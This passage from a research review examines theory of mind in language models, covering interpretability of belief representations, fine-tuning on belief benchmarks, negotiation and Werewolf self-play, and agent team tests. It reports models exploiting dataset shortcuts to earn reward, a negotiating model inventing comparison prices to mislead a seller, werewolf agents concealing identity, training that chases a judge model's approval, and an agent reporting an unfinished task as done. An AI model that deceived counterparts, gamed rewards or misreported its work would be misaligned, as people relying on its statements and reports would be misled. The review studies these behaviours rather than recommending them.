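The second is a "router" at the end of the question, which selects whose colour the model reports. To isolate it, Steele and colleagues gave models a separate sentence about somebody's belief, with a different object and colour, and copied a small part of the resulting activity into the neutral question "The cup is". Models normally answer this question with the real colour, but after the copy they always gave the colour Anna believed the cup to be, never the colour from the other sentence. A different router selected the real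 colour in the same way. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B, a base model, cut its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing the reality router instead changed that accuracy by less than a percentage point.

The router, but not the slot, passes a test close to the one set out earlier for Sally, in which an intervention must change the answer about her belief without changing the answer about the marble. The same study also gives an unusually clear example of a probe finding information that the tested mechanism doesn't use. In an instruction-tuned Qwen model, a linear probe at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the clause about belief or the clause about reality, but the slot that controls the answer doesn't distinguish between the two.

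The router does not seem to be specific to beliefs. According to Steele and colleagues, their companion paper *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) finds that the same slot and a shared router also handle sentences about fictions, hypotheticals and other times. A model would then process "Anna thinks the cup is blue" much like "in the film, the cup is blue". It could keep both separate from the facts without treating Anna as someone with a mind.

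Anna's belief differs from a film in that it should change with what she perceives and guide what she does. Steele and colleagues tested whether belief follows perception, using stories in which Anna and Ben each paint a cup and Carol sees only one of them do it. When the story changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about her belief in 99% of cases. The painting order was random, so repeating the last colour would not have worked. The inferred belief also ended up in the same slot as a belief that the text states outright. Models with 3 billion parameters failed the task or depended on the painting order, whereas those with 7 billion solved it, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors.

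The link to action was weaker in the models whose internals researchers have studied. Bortoletto and colleagues report that the base version of Llama-2-70B was right about a mistaken character's belief 87% of the time but predicted that character's next action only 52% of the time, close to guessing. Steering raised accuracy on actions to 80%, so the model already had much of what it needed to predict them. Someone who knows that Noor thinks the pitcher holds oat milk should be able to work out that she will pour it for the customer who asked for oat milk, but without steering the model often got such predictions wrong.

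The objection is therefore right that these components also do other work, but a belief model doesn't need components that do nothing else. The interactive POMDP handles Sally's belief with the same rule of probability that it uses for the position of a tiger, and van der Meulen and colleagues noted that theory of mind in people also draws on many processes. The test is whether the system keeps a mistaken belief separate from the facts and updates it according to what the person has witnessed. By that standard, several language models represent simple beliefs, and training on next-word prediction alone was enough to produce at least the separation between belief and fact. They fall short of a full theory of mind to the extent that they fail to use the belief to predict what the person will do.

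### Short stories and spectators

All these findings come from short stories that researchers generated from templates, because an intervention works only if two stories differ in exactly one respect, and most ordinary stories stop making sense when one event changes. The findings may therefore reflect a few phrasings rather than a general ability. Steele and colleagues partly tested this by replacing "believes" with "reckons" and "is convinced", and the router still worked. Changes of wording did disturb the belief representations that Bortoletto and colleagues probed, but they studied older models, which had to infer the belief from a longer story.

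In the templates, characters also learn only from what they see or do, and the text states what that is. In the two-box game, a rule about the window worked until the partner got a phone call. A similar test here would use a story in which Carla doesn't see Bob fill the bottle but later reads the label, hears him describe it or smells the beer. If the same lookback retrieved the right drink for Carla's belief each time, it would be much harder to dismiss as a rule about the phrase "can observe". None of these studies tested the mechanism this way.

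Reading about agents is also easier than interacting with them. The narrator of a story has already picked out the relevant people and usually mentions who was in the room. The model only observes, as ToMnet did. It never has to decide whether someone's knowledge matters, and it faces no consequences if its answer is wrong. By contrast, a model helping with a shared document has to notice that one of its users has not opened the latest version, even though this isn't written in the document.

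## Fine-tuning language models on belief questions and social interaction

Predicting text only occasionally requires a language model to track what someone believes. Fine-tuning, further training on a chosen task, can focus entirely on beliefs. For example, a developer can give the model a story, ask where a character named Sally will look for an object, and reward only the right answer. If systems lack models of others' beliefs because their training objective does not explicitly include beliefs, this fine-tuning should help them form such models.

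The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes reasoning and an answer, a program compares the answer with the correct one, and training makes responses like the correct ones more likely. Because the program checks only the answer, any reasoning that leads to the correct answer receives full reward.

### High scores that do not carry over

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, applied this method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. They drew training questions from three datasets:

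- FANToM consists of conversations that characters join and leave, so that each misses part of what the others discuss.
- Hi-ToM consists of computer-generated stories in which characters move an object between containers and leave the room. Its questions range from first-order ("Where does Anne think the marble is?") to fourth-order, which nest four people's beliefs.
- ExploreToM consists of stories that a search program made deliberately hard for language models.

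Sarangi and Salam trained models on each dataset alone and in every combination, which made seven training mixes. They tested each model on twelve tasks. The tasks that were new to every model included OpenToM, a separate set of stories about moved objects, and two FANToM tasks that require listing all the characters who know a given piece of information. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

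| Model | FANToM | Hi-ToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answers directly | 20.5 | 40.6 | 60.5 | 55.3 | 29.6 |
| Untrained, reasons first | 27.0 | 44.4 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Trained on FANToM | 91.5 | 41.7 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| Trained on Hi-ToM | 18.5 | 82.9 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| Trained on ExploreToM | 14.5 | 37.1 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| Trained on all three | 92.0 | 81.2 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

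Every model became good at what it was trained on, but on OpenToM all seven scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, about the same as the model before fine-tuning when it reasoned before answering.

The list tasks are stronger evidence against the idea that the model tracks who knows what, because they use the same kind of conversation as the FANToM training. A model that kept such a record could use it for both kinds of question. The added difficulty of getting every name right doesn't explain the result. A model that was right about each of five characters 91.5% of the time, independently, would get the whole list right 64% of the time. The model trained on FANToM scored 40.9%, slightly less than without training.

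### When fourth-order questions become the easy ones

Sarangi and Salam also trained models on Hi-ToM questions of particular orders. The table again gives percentages of correct answers.

| Trained on | First-order | Second-order | Third-order | Fourth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First-order only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth-order only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
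| First- to third-order | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

The untrained model mostly did worse as the nesting got deeper, as people do. Training on the first three orders reversed this, and the model did best on fourth-order questions, which it had not been trained on. Someone who could work out what Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks would surely find it easier to say what Jack thinks. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had exploited patterns in the templates that generate the stories.

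The structure of the stories suggests how this could happen. Suppose five characters leave a room one at a time. Once anyone named in the question has left, later moves can't affect the answer, because that person didn't see them. The right answer is therefore wherever the object was when the first of the named characters left. A fourth-order question names four of the five characters, so if the names are random, they include the first person to leave 80% of the time. A model that ignored the names and always answered with the object's location at the first departure would be right on at least 80% of fourth-order questions, 60% of third-order, 40% of second-order and 20% of first-order ones.

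The model trained only on fourth-order questions scored 85.8%, 73.3%, 52.5% and 35.0%, which is close to that pattern, with some additional correct answers where nobody had moved the object in between. This explanation is a conjecture, since nobody has checked whether the model used such a rule, and some Hi-ToM stories have several rounds of entering and leaving. But it shows that a question involving more beliefs can be answered with less attention to any of them.

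### Auditing the datasets

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found the same reversal in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. Their model, trained on Hi-ToM, scored over 95% on third- and fourth-order questions but 89.5% on the easier ones, and its written reasoning was incoherent. They then audited eight theory-of-mind datasets for shortcuts.

In the audit, the researchers first show a language model a small sample of questions with their answers and ask it to propose shortcuts. They turn each proposal into a simple program and run it on other questions from the same dataset. They flag the dataset if any program beats guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They also check for wording that gives the answer away, such as a tendency for the right option to be longer.

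Four of the eight datasets failed: Hi-ToM, FANToM, ExploreToM and ToMi, an older set of Sally–Anne stories. The Hi-ToM shortcut is to answer with the object's location when the first person named in the question left. It gets 95% of all questions right, and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones. One Hi-ToM story appears in full in Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* The question is where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks a tangerine is. The tangerine is in a blue pantry when Oliver first leaves, and "blue pantry" is correct, so the other three names are unnecessary. (Oliver leaves twice more, and by the last time it is in a red drawer, so the rule does depend on picking the right exit.)

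Two rules correctly answer 87% of the questions in ExploreToM. One answers with the only or most prominent room in the story, and the other answers with the container mentioned last. In FANToM, answering "yes" to "Does this person know…?" whenever the person's name appears in a short extract of the conversation is right 85% of the time.

The case against ToMi is weaker. It rests on two rules, which are to name the last container when the question asks where something "really" is, and the first container when it asks where something was "at the beginning". These are the correct ways to answer those questions, so a model that follows them isn't exploiting a spurious pattern. The rules do show that many ToMi questions don't concern beliefs, which matters if the dataset is used for training.

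Zhong and colleagues then trained models on ExploreToM and tested them on Hi-ToM. With reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 62.0% to 94.3% on ExploreToM but fell from 43.6% to 35.3% on Hi-ToM. Supervised training on the right answers had almost the same effect. Sarangi and Salam also trained a model on ExploreToM, and its Hi-ToM score fell from 44.4% to 37.1%. An AI judge rated the logical consistency of the model's reasoning on ExploreToM at 4.5 out of 10 before training and 1.0 after.

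### Training on data that passed the audit

OpenToM passed the audit, and Zhong and colleagues trained on about 2,800 of its questions. They compared the result with two methods that guide the language model's reasoning without changing the model. SimToM has the model rewrite the story to include only the events the relevant character knows about, then answer from that version. AutoToM has the model propose what a character might believe and want, score each possibility against what the character saw and did, and answer from the best one. It is a form of inverse planning in which a language model supplies the hypotheses and the probabilities. The table gives the percentage of questions Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly. "Attitude" questions ask how a character feels about what another has done.

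| Method | First-order | Second-order | Attitude | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.7 | 45.7 | 36 | 46.4 |
| SimToM | 54.7 | 45.7 | 47 | 49.7 |
| AutoToM | 61.0 | 57.3 | 43 | 56.9 |
| Supervised training on answers | 95.0 | 77.3 | 65 | 83.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer only | 92.7 | 79.0 | 36 | 78.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, written reasoning | 95.0 | 87.7 | 76 | 89.1 |

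The 32-point lead over AutoToM mostly reflects training on OpenToM, which AutoToM did not have. A model trained only on first-order questions provides a better comparison. It scored 74.3% on second-order questions, compared with 65.3% for supervised training and 57.3% for AutoToM. Its stories still came from the same dataset, but in this test second-order questions remained harder than first-order ones, as expected.

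Reinforcement learning beat supervised training only when the model wrote out its reasoning. The supervised models learned from answers alone, so the comparison doesn't show what supervised training on good reasoning would achieve. Their learning rate was also 20 times lower, which may have hurt their performance.

Two further tests suggest that the written reasoning helped the model answer correctly. Zhong and colleagues removed the final answer from the trained model's reasoning and gave the rest to the untrained model, whose accuracy rose from 46.4% to 74.7%. They also changed a word or two in each story, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the right answer changed. This lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 81.2% for the model trained with reinforcement learning, and from 83.1% to 66.0% for the model trained with supervision. About half of the remaining mistakes came from losing track of the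 person or object in question, for example by answering a second-order question as if it were first-order.

### How far the two papers disagree

Sarangi and Salam conclude that small models don't learn a general theory of mind from reinforcement learning, while Zhong and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning elicits theory of mind if the data has no easy shortcuts. Their main scores conflict less than their conclusions do. The scores of around 60% on OpenToM come from models that weren't trained on it, while the 89.1% comes from a model that was. Sarangi and Salam's models also scored between 79% and 93% on nearly everything they were trained on.

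The conflict is about transfer, and Zhong and colleagues' gains there are modest. Training on OpenToM with written reasoning raised their model's score from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, a dataset of conversations that also passed the audit, and from 62.0% to 71.0% on ExploreToM. Supervised training lowered the ToMATO score to 56.8%. Because Zhong and colleagues had flagged ExploreToM, the 2.9-point gain on ToMATO is the cleanest evidence that the skill transfers.

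Zhong and colleagues attribute disagreements in this field to the choice of data, and the evidence is consistent with that. All three of Sarangi and Salam's training sets failed the audit, while both groups used the same base model and found that training on ExploreToM lowered performance on Hi-ToM. But the clean and flagged datasets also differ in other ways. OpenToM, for instance, includes questions about attitudes as well as locations, and Zhong and colleagues found no clean dataset that goes beyond second-order questions. It is also unclear whether Sarangi and Salam's model used the FANToM shortcuts found in the audit, since those apply to different kinds of question from the one it was trained on. Nobody seems to have trained one model on clean data and another on the same amount of flagged data, then tested both on FANToM's list questions.

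### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

When the reward depends only on the answer, a model's reasoning can disappear. Lu and colleagues trained models of several sizes on Hi-ToM and ExploreToM. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, improved from 23.8% to 85.8% on fourth-order questions it had not been trained on. One with 1.5 billion parameters nearly doubled its Hi-ToM score while its responses became 88% shorter. Both often repeated the answer instead of giving reasoning.

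Their best 7-billion-parameter model kept reasoning at length. Giving GPT-4o-mini that reasoning, minus the concluding sentence, raised its accuracy on fourth-order questions from 30.5% to 77.3%. So training on flagged data doesn't always ruin a model's reasoning, though it did in Zhong and colleagues' experiment.

*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) addresses the weakness described earlier, that models can correctly identify what Noor believes about the milk and still fail to predict what she will do. The models had to write a short if-then rule before answering, such as "if Noor thinks there is oat milk in the pitcher, she will pour it." This method averaged 74.2% across four datasets and five model sizes, compared with 67.0% for reinforcement learning with free-form reasoning.

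The rules helped least on BigToM, the only one of the four benchmarks that tests how beliefs lead to actions, although the idea should have helped most there. They added 0.3 to 2.4 points on BigToM for models with at least 3 billion parameters, compared with 10 to 16 points on ToMi and 11 to 12 on Hi-ToM, both of which failed Zhong and colleagues' audit. The reward also did not depend on whether a rule made sense. Rules written by the two smallest models made GPT-4o-mini less accurate, even though those models had improved at answering BigToM questions.

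A developer can score the reasoning directly. In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) had experts write 800 questions designed so that shortcuts would fail, and used 700 of them for training. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct, whether the model reasons in order from social cues to mental states, then to goals and a response, whether each step fits the story, and whether the reasoning is reasonably concise. Models trained this way improved on eight tests, six of which came from datasets not used in training. The 4-billion-parameter version outscored the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on all eight. This is broader transfer than Sarangi and Salam found, but the tests also cover emotions, motives and white lies, so a gain across all of them is only partly a gain on false beliefs.

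### Learning by conversation

In *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a model learns by taking part in conversations through self-play, rather than by answering questions about a story. A single network plays every participant at once, with a separate description of each one's role.

In the first setting, two characters have conflicting goals, such as getting fried chicken tonight and eating healthily. When the conversation ends, GPT-5 scores each character on seven criteria, including how far it achieved its goal and how the relationship changed, and the total is the reward. Jiang and colleagues had the trained model talk to the original Qwen2.5-7B in 100 conversations. The trained model did moderately better on the criteria it had trained on, and much better on some that it hadn't, especially seeking compromise.

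None of these criteria tests whether the model knows what its partner believes. A model can propose "fried chicken tonight and salad tomorrow" from the two stated goals alone. The closest criterion is keeping a secret, which involves controlling what the partner knows, but all the models scored almost the same on it.

The second setting is Werewolf, in which a few players secretly belong to a werewolf team and the others try to vote them out. A werewolf survives by making the villagers falsely believe it is one of them. Players on the winning side received a reward of 1, or 0.75 if they had been voted out, and the losers received nothing. With training, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%.

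Jiang and colleagues also report that werewolves who survived had concealed their identity in 59% of cases, compared with 35% for those who were eliminated. Both groups were trained players, so the comparison shows that concealment is correlated with survival, but not that training produced the concealment. The researchers didn't ask any player what another player believed. A werewolf could learn that claiming to be the Seer, a villager with special knowledge, tends to work, without keeping track of which players believe it.

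The judge in the first setting is also an agent with beliefs. The reward depends on what GPT-5 believes happened in the conversation, so training favours whatever makes a good impression, whether or not the impression is accurate. In Wu and colleagues' study, the model that scores reasoning steps agreed with human experts on 87.5% of 200 pairs, so on about one pair in eight, training would push the wrong way. In Jiang and colleagues' study, GPT-5 both supplied the rewards and graded the results. Neither study tested whether the trained model had learned anything about what its judge believes, as opposed to what the judge tends to like.

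### Learning by bargaining

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, avoid a judge by rewarding only the terms of the deal. Their method, SocialRL, trains a 4-billion-parameter model to act for a user in six kinds of negotiation. When haggling over a price p, for example, the buyer earns

r = (p_max − p) / (p_max − p_min)

kept between 0 and 1, where p_min is the best price the buyer could hope for and p_max the worst. In one example the seller asks $275 and the buyer's target is $209. The untrained model opened at $209 and ended up paying $275, for a reward of 0. After training, it opened at $150, refused $250 and paid $190, for a reward of 1.

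The untrained model averaged 0.389 across the six negotiation tasks. Six specialists, each trained on one task, averaged 0.619 on their own tasks, level with GPT-5.1 but behind GPT-5.5 at 0.708. The table shows how four of the specialists did on each other's tasks. Craigslist and Marketplace involve negotiating prices, Job Interview five contract terms, and Calendar a meeting time.

| Trained on | Craigslist | Marketplace | Job Interview | Calendar |
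|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.318 | 0.174 | 0.479 | 0.301 |
| Craigslist | 0.583 | 0.491 | 0.447 | 0.266 |
| Marketplace | 0.502 | 0.838 | 0.371 | 0.268 |
| Job Interview | 0.328 | 0.161 | 0.594 | 0.373 |
| Calendar | 0.167 | 0.172 | 0.311 | 0.540 |

Skill at haggling carried over to other haggling, but between other pairs of tasks, training on one often hurt performance on the other. All four tasks involve someone with private preferences, so a better general understanding of the other side should have helped in each. The specialists had therefore probably learned mostly how to play the game they were trained on.

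The changes in their behaviour fit this. Before training, 62% of the buyer's opening messages in Marketplace revealed its budget or the most it would pay. Afterwards almost none did, and the buyer's average opening offer fell from 96% of its limit to 36%. Both changes affect what the seller can work out, but hiding the limit and starting low are good policies against nearly any seller.

The Craigslist buyer also began to cite the prices of similar goods. It had no information about these goods, so it made up some of the claims. Such a bluff works by giving the seller a false belief. The model started doing this while it was learning to imitate example negotiations, before reinforcement learning began, so the reward did not cause it.

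In a separate experiment, Hua and colleagues trained the model to reason explicitly about its counterpart. At each turn it had to infer the counterpart's goals, choose an action, and predict the response. As with EpiAgent, this reasoning helped only after training. Asking an untrained model to do it lowered the model's average score in four negotiations from 0.454 to 0.353. Supervised training on examples written by GPT-5.2 raised the score to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for training on the same kind of examples without the reasoning.

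The trained models that predicted the counterpart's next action more accurately also negotiated better, whereas accuracy about the counterpart's preferences had little relation to performance. Training improved both prediction and negotiation, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other, but it suggests that knowing a counterpart's preferences is of limited use to a negotiator who can't predict their actions.

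These measures cover what the counterpart wants and will do, but not what it believes. In a negotiation over price, the most important belief is the seller's estimate of how much the buyer would pay. A researcher could stop the game after the buyer bluffs, ask the buyer what it thinks the seller's estimate is, and compare the answer with the seller's actual estimate. In half the games, the researcher could block the bluff from reaching the seller and tell the buyer. A buyer that tracks the seller's beliefs should give a different answer in those games, even though its own limit and everything it had said would be the same.

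## Tests of frontier models: answering questions about beliefs and acting on them

A buyer can state what the seller believes and still fail to use that knowledge when choosing an offer. Tests of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, therefore need to measure both how well a model answers questions about others' beliefs and how well it acts given those beliefs.

### Predicting an opponent and playing against it

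Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call these abilities literal and functional theory of mind. The literal kind covers any prediction about another agent, including its beliefs and next move, and the functional kind is adapting to that agent. Saying that Sally will look in the basket is literal, while waiting for her beside the basket is functional. Most benchmarks test only the literal kind because their designers borrowed from tests for people, who normally act on what they know. For example, someone who notices that an opponent always plays rock will start playing paper.

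To see whether language models do the same, Riemer and colleagues had them play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that never changed its move. They measured functional theory of mind by regret:

regret = Σ (r*_t − r_t)

Here r*_t is the reward in round t from the best reply to this opponent, and r_t is the reward the model got. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so perfect play has a regret of 0 per round and random play a regret of 1. The researchers also had each model predict the opponent's moves, and calculated the regret it would have had if it had always played the best reply to its own prediction.

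| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2-70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama-2-70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral-8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama-2-70B predicted the opponent almost perfectly but played little better than at random. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this the "knowing-doing gap".

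But a low functional score can also reflect poor decision-making by a system that models its partner accurately. Riemer and colleagues told a newer model, Llama-3-70B, what the opponent was about to play. Its regret was still 0.24, or 0.15 when the prompt also stressed maximising reward, while the simple program reached 0.08 without being told. Because the model had been given the opponent's move, its remaining errors must have come from choosing the reply.

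A high functional score can also mislead. The DeepSeek model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it moves, beat the simple program while predicting the opponent's move only 63.7% of the time. A player can do this by repeating whatever won the last round, without predicting anything. That strategy would also explain why the model's regret rose to 0.91 against an opponent that played in a tit-for-tat style, although it coped well with partners of that type in a coordination game. No opponent in these games holds a false belief. The models had to adapt to a habit, as the agents in Weis and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma did.

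### FANToM three years on

*FANToM* (2023), which supplied some of the training data for the fine-tuning experiments, is a purely literal test. Kim, Sclar and colleagues had models read each whole conversation and answer several types of question about it. Some questions are about what a person believes about information shared while they were absent. For others, the model must list everyone who knows that information, or everyone who could answer a question about it. Under the strictest scoring, a model gets credit for a scenario only if it answers all of these questions correctly.

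GPT-4 had the best strict score in 2023, at 12.3%. A 2026 re-run with newer models used 174 of the 870 sets of questions, sampled to keep the original mix of difficulty and length. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The graduate students who took the original test scored 87.5%.

With 174 sets, the margin of error on GPT-5.5's score is about seven percentage points either way, so sampling error doesn't explain the gap between the model and the students. The rise since 2023 is harder to measure exactly. The original run marked answers by simple text-matching, which may have rejected some correct ones, while the re-run used a language model. The questions have also been public for three years, so newer models may have seen them in training. Still, the change in marking alone is unlikely to explain a rise as large as 55 points.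 The strict score is also hard to earn with the shortcuts that Zhong and colleagues found in this dataset, because each shortcut works for only one type of question.

The strict score also makes the models look further from human performance than they are on any single question. If a scenario had five questions and a model had an independent 92% chance of getting each one right, it would get all five right 66% of the time. The models differ from people in how consistently they answer different types of question. The students scored about the same on every type, as one would expect if each relied on a single picture of who heard what. The models did much better when choosing between two stated beliefs than when listing everyone who knew something, the task on which Sarangi and Salam's fine-tuned models failed to improve.

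The models sometimes credited people with too much knowledge and sometimes with too little. In one conversation, Nathaniel arrives after Josue has described volunteering in a village in Ecuador. Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as if he had heard the story, the same mistake a child makes in expecting Sally to look in the box. GPT-5.5 tended to leave people off its lists unless the conversation showed explicitly that they had taken the information in.

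A few answers marked wrong are arguably right. In one example, Collin explains a family tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves, Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes Nina doesn't know about the tradition. The model answered that he believes she does, since he seems to have mistaken her for someone who heard about it. The model's answer is a reasonable account of a false belief and a better one than the answer key gives.

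### EnactToM

Unlike FANToM, where the model only observes, *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of language-model agents, usually two or three, in a simulated house. Each agent has private information, can't enter some rooms and can send only a few messages. *EnactToM* scores each task on whether the team completes it and on whether the agents can afterwards answer questions about what their teammates know.

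In one task, three agents have one message each and must put a picture frame on the right kitchen cabinet. Agent 0 knows which cabinet it is but can't enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows that the frame is in a closet it can't enter. Agent 2 can fetch the frame and place it but knows neither fact. Agent 0 should have named the cabinet straight away, but it did other jobs first, so agent 1 guessed a cabinet, agent 2 put the frame there, and agent 1 reported that everything was finished. Agent 0 sent the right cabinet's number on turn 16, too late to move the frame. It hadn't anticipated that a teammate without this information would guess.

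A program writes the tasks, starting from a goal in a formal language. The notation K_B(φ) means that agent B knows fact φ, because B has observed it or a teammate has told B. K_A(K_B(φ)) means that A knows that B knows it. A task has to pass several checks:

- The number of nested K's must match the depth requested, which is between one and three. When Juneja and colleagues went through 50 tasks by hand, they judged the depth valid in 49.
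- To check solvability, a compiler turns the goal into an ordinary planning problem. It adds "observe" steps, by which agents learn what they can see, and "inform" steps, each of which uses up one message. If a planner can find a sequence of steps that reaches the goal, the task has a solution.
- Two language models must both approve the task's quality, including whether it needs more than one agent.
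- In a trial run, every agent receives everyone's private information. If the team still fails, the difficulty lies in moving around or handling objects, and the program rejects the task.

A weakness of the depth check is that success depends only on the physical part of the goal, such as where the frame ends up. The K's are only used to generate the questions at the end, so a team may not need to reason three levels deep to achieve a goal with three nested K's.

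### What a score of zero means

Juneja and colleagues ran every task three times. Their main measure counts a task as solved only if the team succeeds in all three runs, because they regard one success in three as luck. On the hard half of the benchmark, all seven models scored 0.0% on this measure. They averaged 45.0% on the belief questions, but that figure is an average over single runs rather than requiring success in all three. The table gives both measures for both abilities, as percentages.

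| Model | Tasks, average run | Belief questions, average run | Tasks, all three runs | Belief questions, all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 6.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 37.5 |
| o3 | 5.0 | 52.5 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3 | 44.2 | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 44.2 | 0.0 | 17.5 |
| Gemini-Flash | 4.2 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 8.3 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.3 | 31.7 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
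| Average | 5.2 | 45.0 | 0.0 | 16.4 |

The fair comparisons are 5.2% with 45.0%, or 0.0% with 16.4%. The 0.0% adds little to the 5.2%, because a team that succeeded at random in 5% of runs would succeed three times in a row on only about one task in 8,000, and the percentages imply that each model attempted only 40 tasks from each half. The gap is still wide on either measure, though a model could guess correctly whether a teammate thinks the fridge is open but could hardly complete a household job with several steps by luck.

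On the standard half of the benchmark, the gap between acting and answering is not consistent. Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% of tasks in an average run but answered only 27.5% of the belief questions, and Gemini-Pro managed 39.2% and 27.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both. Only o3 showed a clear gap in the expected direction, with 12.5% and 34.2%. (The other three models are hard to interpret because some of their runs never finished, and the scoring counts those as failures.)

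The same generator produced both halves from example tasks. A group of current models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek-v3.2) had failed 90% of the examples used for the hard half, compared with 80% for the standard half. This made the tasks harder for most models, as intended, but every model did better on the belief questions in the hard half. Some of the large gap between answering and acting therefore comes from how the generator selected its examples, so the hard half does not measure how far models in general fail to act on what they know.

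### Planning and communication as rival explanations

The teams could have failed because agents planned badly, communicated badly or didn't track what their teammates knew. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures by hand and classified 37 as breakdowns in coordinating knowledge. Agent 0's silence about the cabinet fits that description. So does the behaviour of an agent that privately wanted the fridge closed when the team needed it open, and told everyone it was about to close it.

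Other cases in the same category may not reflect any particular weakness at modelling beliefs. One agent could send messages only to a single teammate but wrote to a different one. The system told it who it could reach. It then used its one working message on a less important fact, and later tried the blocked teammate again. Some agents asked a teammate to pick up an object that the teammate was already holding. An agent could make these mistakes by losing track of its instructions or the state of the house, as people also do.

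The trial with shared information doesn't separate these explanations, because it removes both the need to work out what teammates don't know and the need to tell them. A better control would give each agent an accurate list of what its teammates know and where they can go, but still require it to pass on facts by message. This would resemble the rock-paper-scissors control, in which the researchers supplied the opponent's next move. If success rose sharply, it would suggest that the agents had failed because they lacked an accurate model of their teammates' beliefs.

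One of Juneja and colleagues' experiments comes close. When they relaxed the rule that private information may not include advice about how to coordinate, the success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. Working out whom to tell what was evidently part of the difficulty, but probably not all of it, since more than half the attempts still failed.

Other recent tests are designed to separate the causes of failure. Prolific, a company that recruits participants for research, worked with researchers at Cambridge and Google on a test in which an agent has to produce a particular belief in another agent through its actions alone, so it can't fail by wording a message badly. *Mind or Message?* (2026) found that simulated agents negotiating with each other wrote fluent, considerate messages but failed to infer each other's hidden states. A functional failure may also have a cause unrelated to theory of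 mind. According to Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, agents in an earlier simulated marketplace accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time, and an agent that never considers a second offer will do badly however well it understands the seller.

These results also go out of date quickly. Neither EnactToM nor the FANToM re-run included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, whose programs cooperated well with unfamiliar partners in Chirra and colleagues' cooking games. Writing a program with two hours to test it is easier than reacting turn by turn in a house, so that success doesn't show that the newer models would pass EnactToM. But it is a good reason not to assume that the zero score still holds for frontier models at the end of 2026.

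### Hearing one side of the story

An assistant often has to judge people it knows only through a user's account. Google Research's *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*, from November 2026, describes a way to test this skill when the right answer is known. The researchers give one simulated character a hidden motive and let it interact with others, including one who represents the user. The user's character then tells the assistant what happened, and the assistant has to infer the motive. They can also change the user's personality, for example by making the user more confident or more insecure.

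The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI越聊越懂你，还是越聊越迎合你？*, reported results for 12 models on a dataset of more than 20,000 examples. The models judged motives much better from the events themselves than from the user's account, and did worst when that account was biased. They sometimes endorsed and strengthened suspicions that had no basis in the events. They often needed more detail than people did to reach the right answer.

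The target of the question is a motive, but a good answer also depends on modelling the user's beliefs. Suppose a user complains that a colleague is undermining her, and one such colleague in five really means harm. If she would complain about 80% of hostile colleagues and 10% of helpful ones, her complaint raises the probability of hostility from 0.2 to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.67

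If the user is insecure and would complain about 90% of hostile colleagues and 60% of helpful ones, the same complaint raises the probability that the colleague is hostile only to 0.27. An assistant that treats her complaint as a record of events has confused her belief with the facts. The conversation also lacks the explicit sign, present in the stories about Sally, that someone missed something.

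Some accuracy is unavoidably lost when a model hears an account instead of watching events, because the account leaves things out and nobody can recover all of them. This drop alone does not show a failure of theory of mind. The comparison with people and the effect of conversation are more informative. A longer exchange lets the assistant ask what the colleague actually said, but extra turns did not reliably help. 凤凰网 reports that models tended to stay consistent with their earlier statements, which could reinforce a mistaken first judgement.

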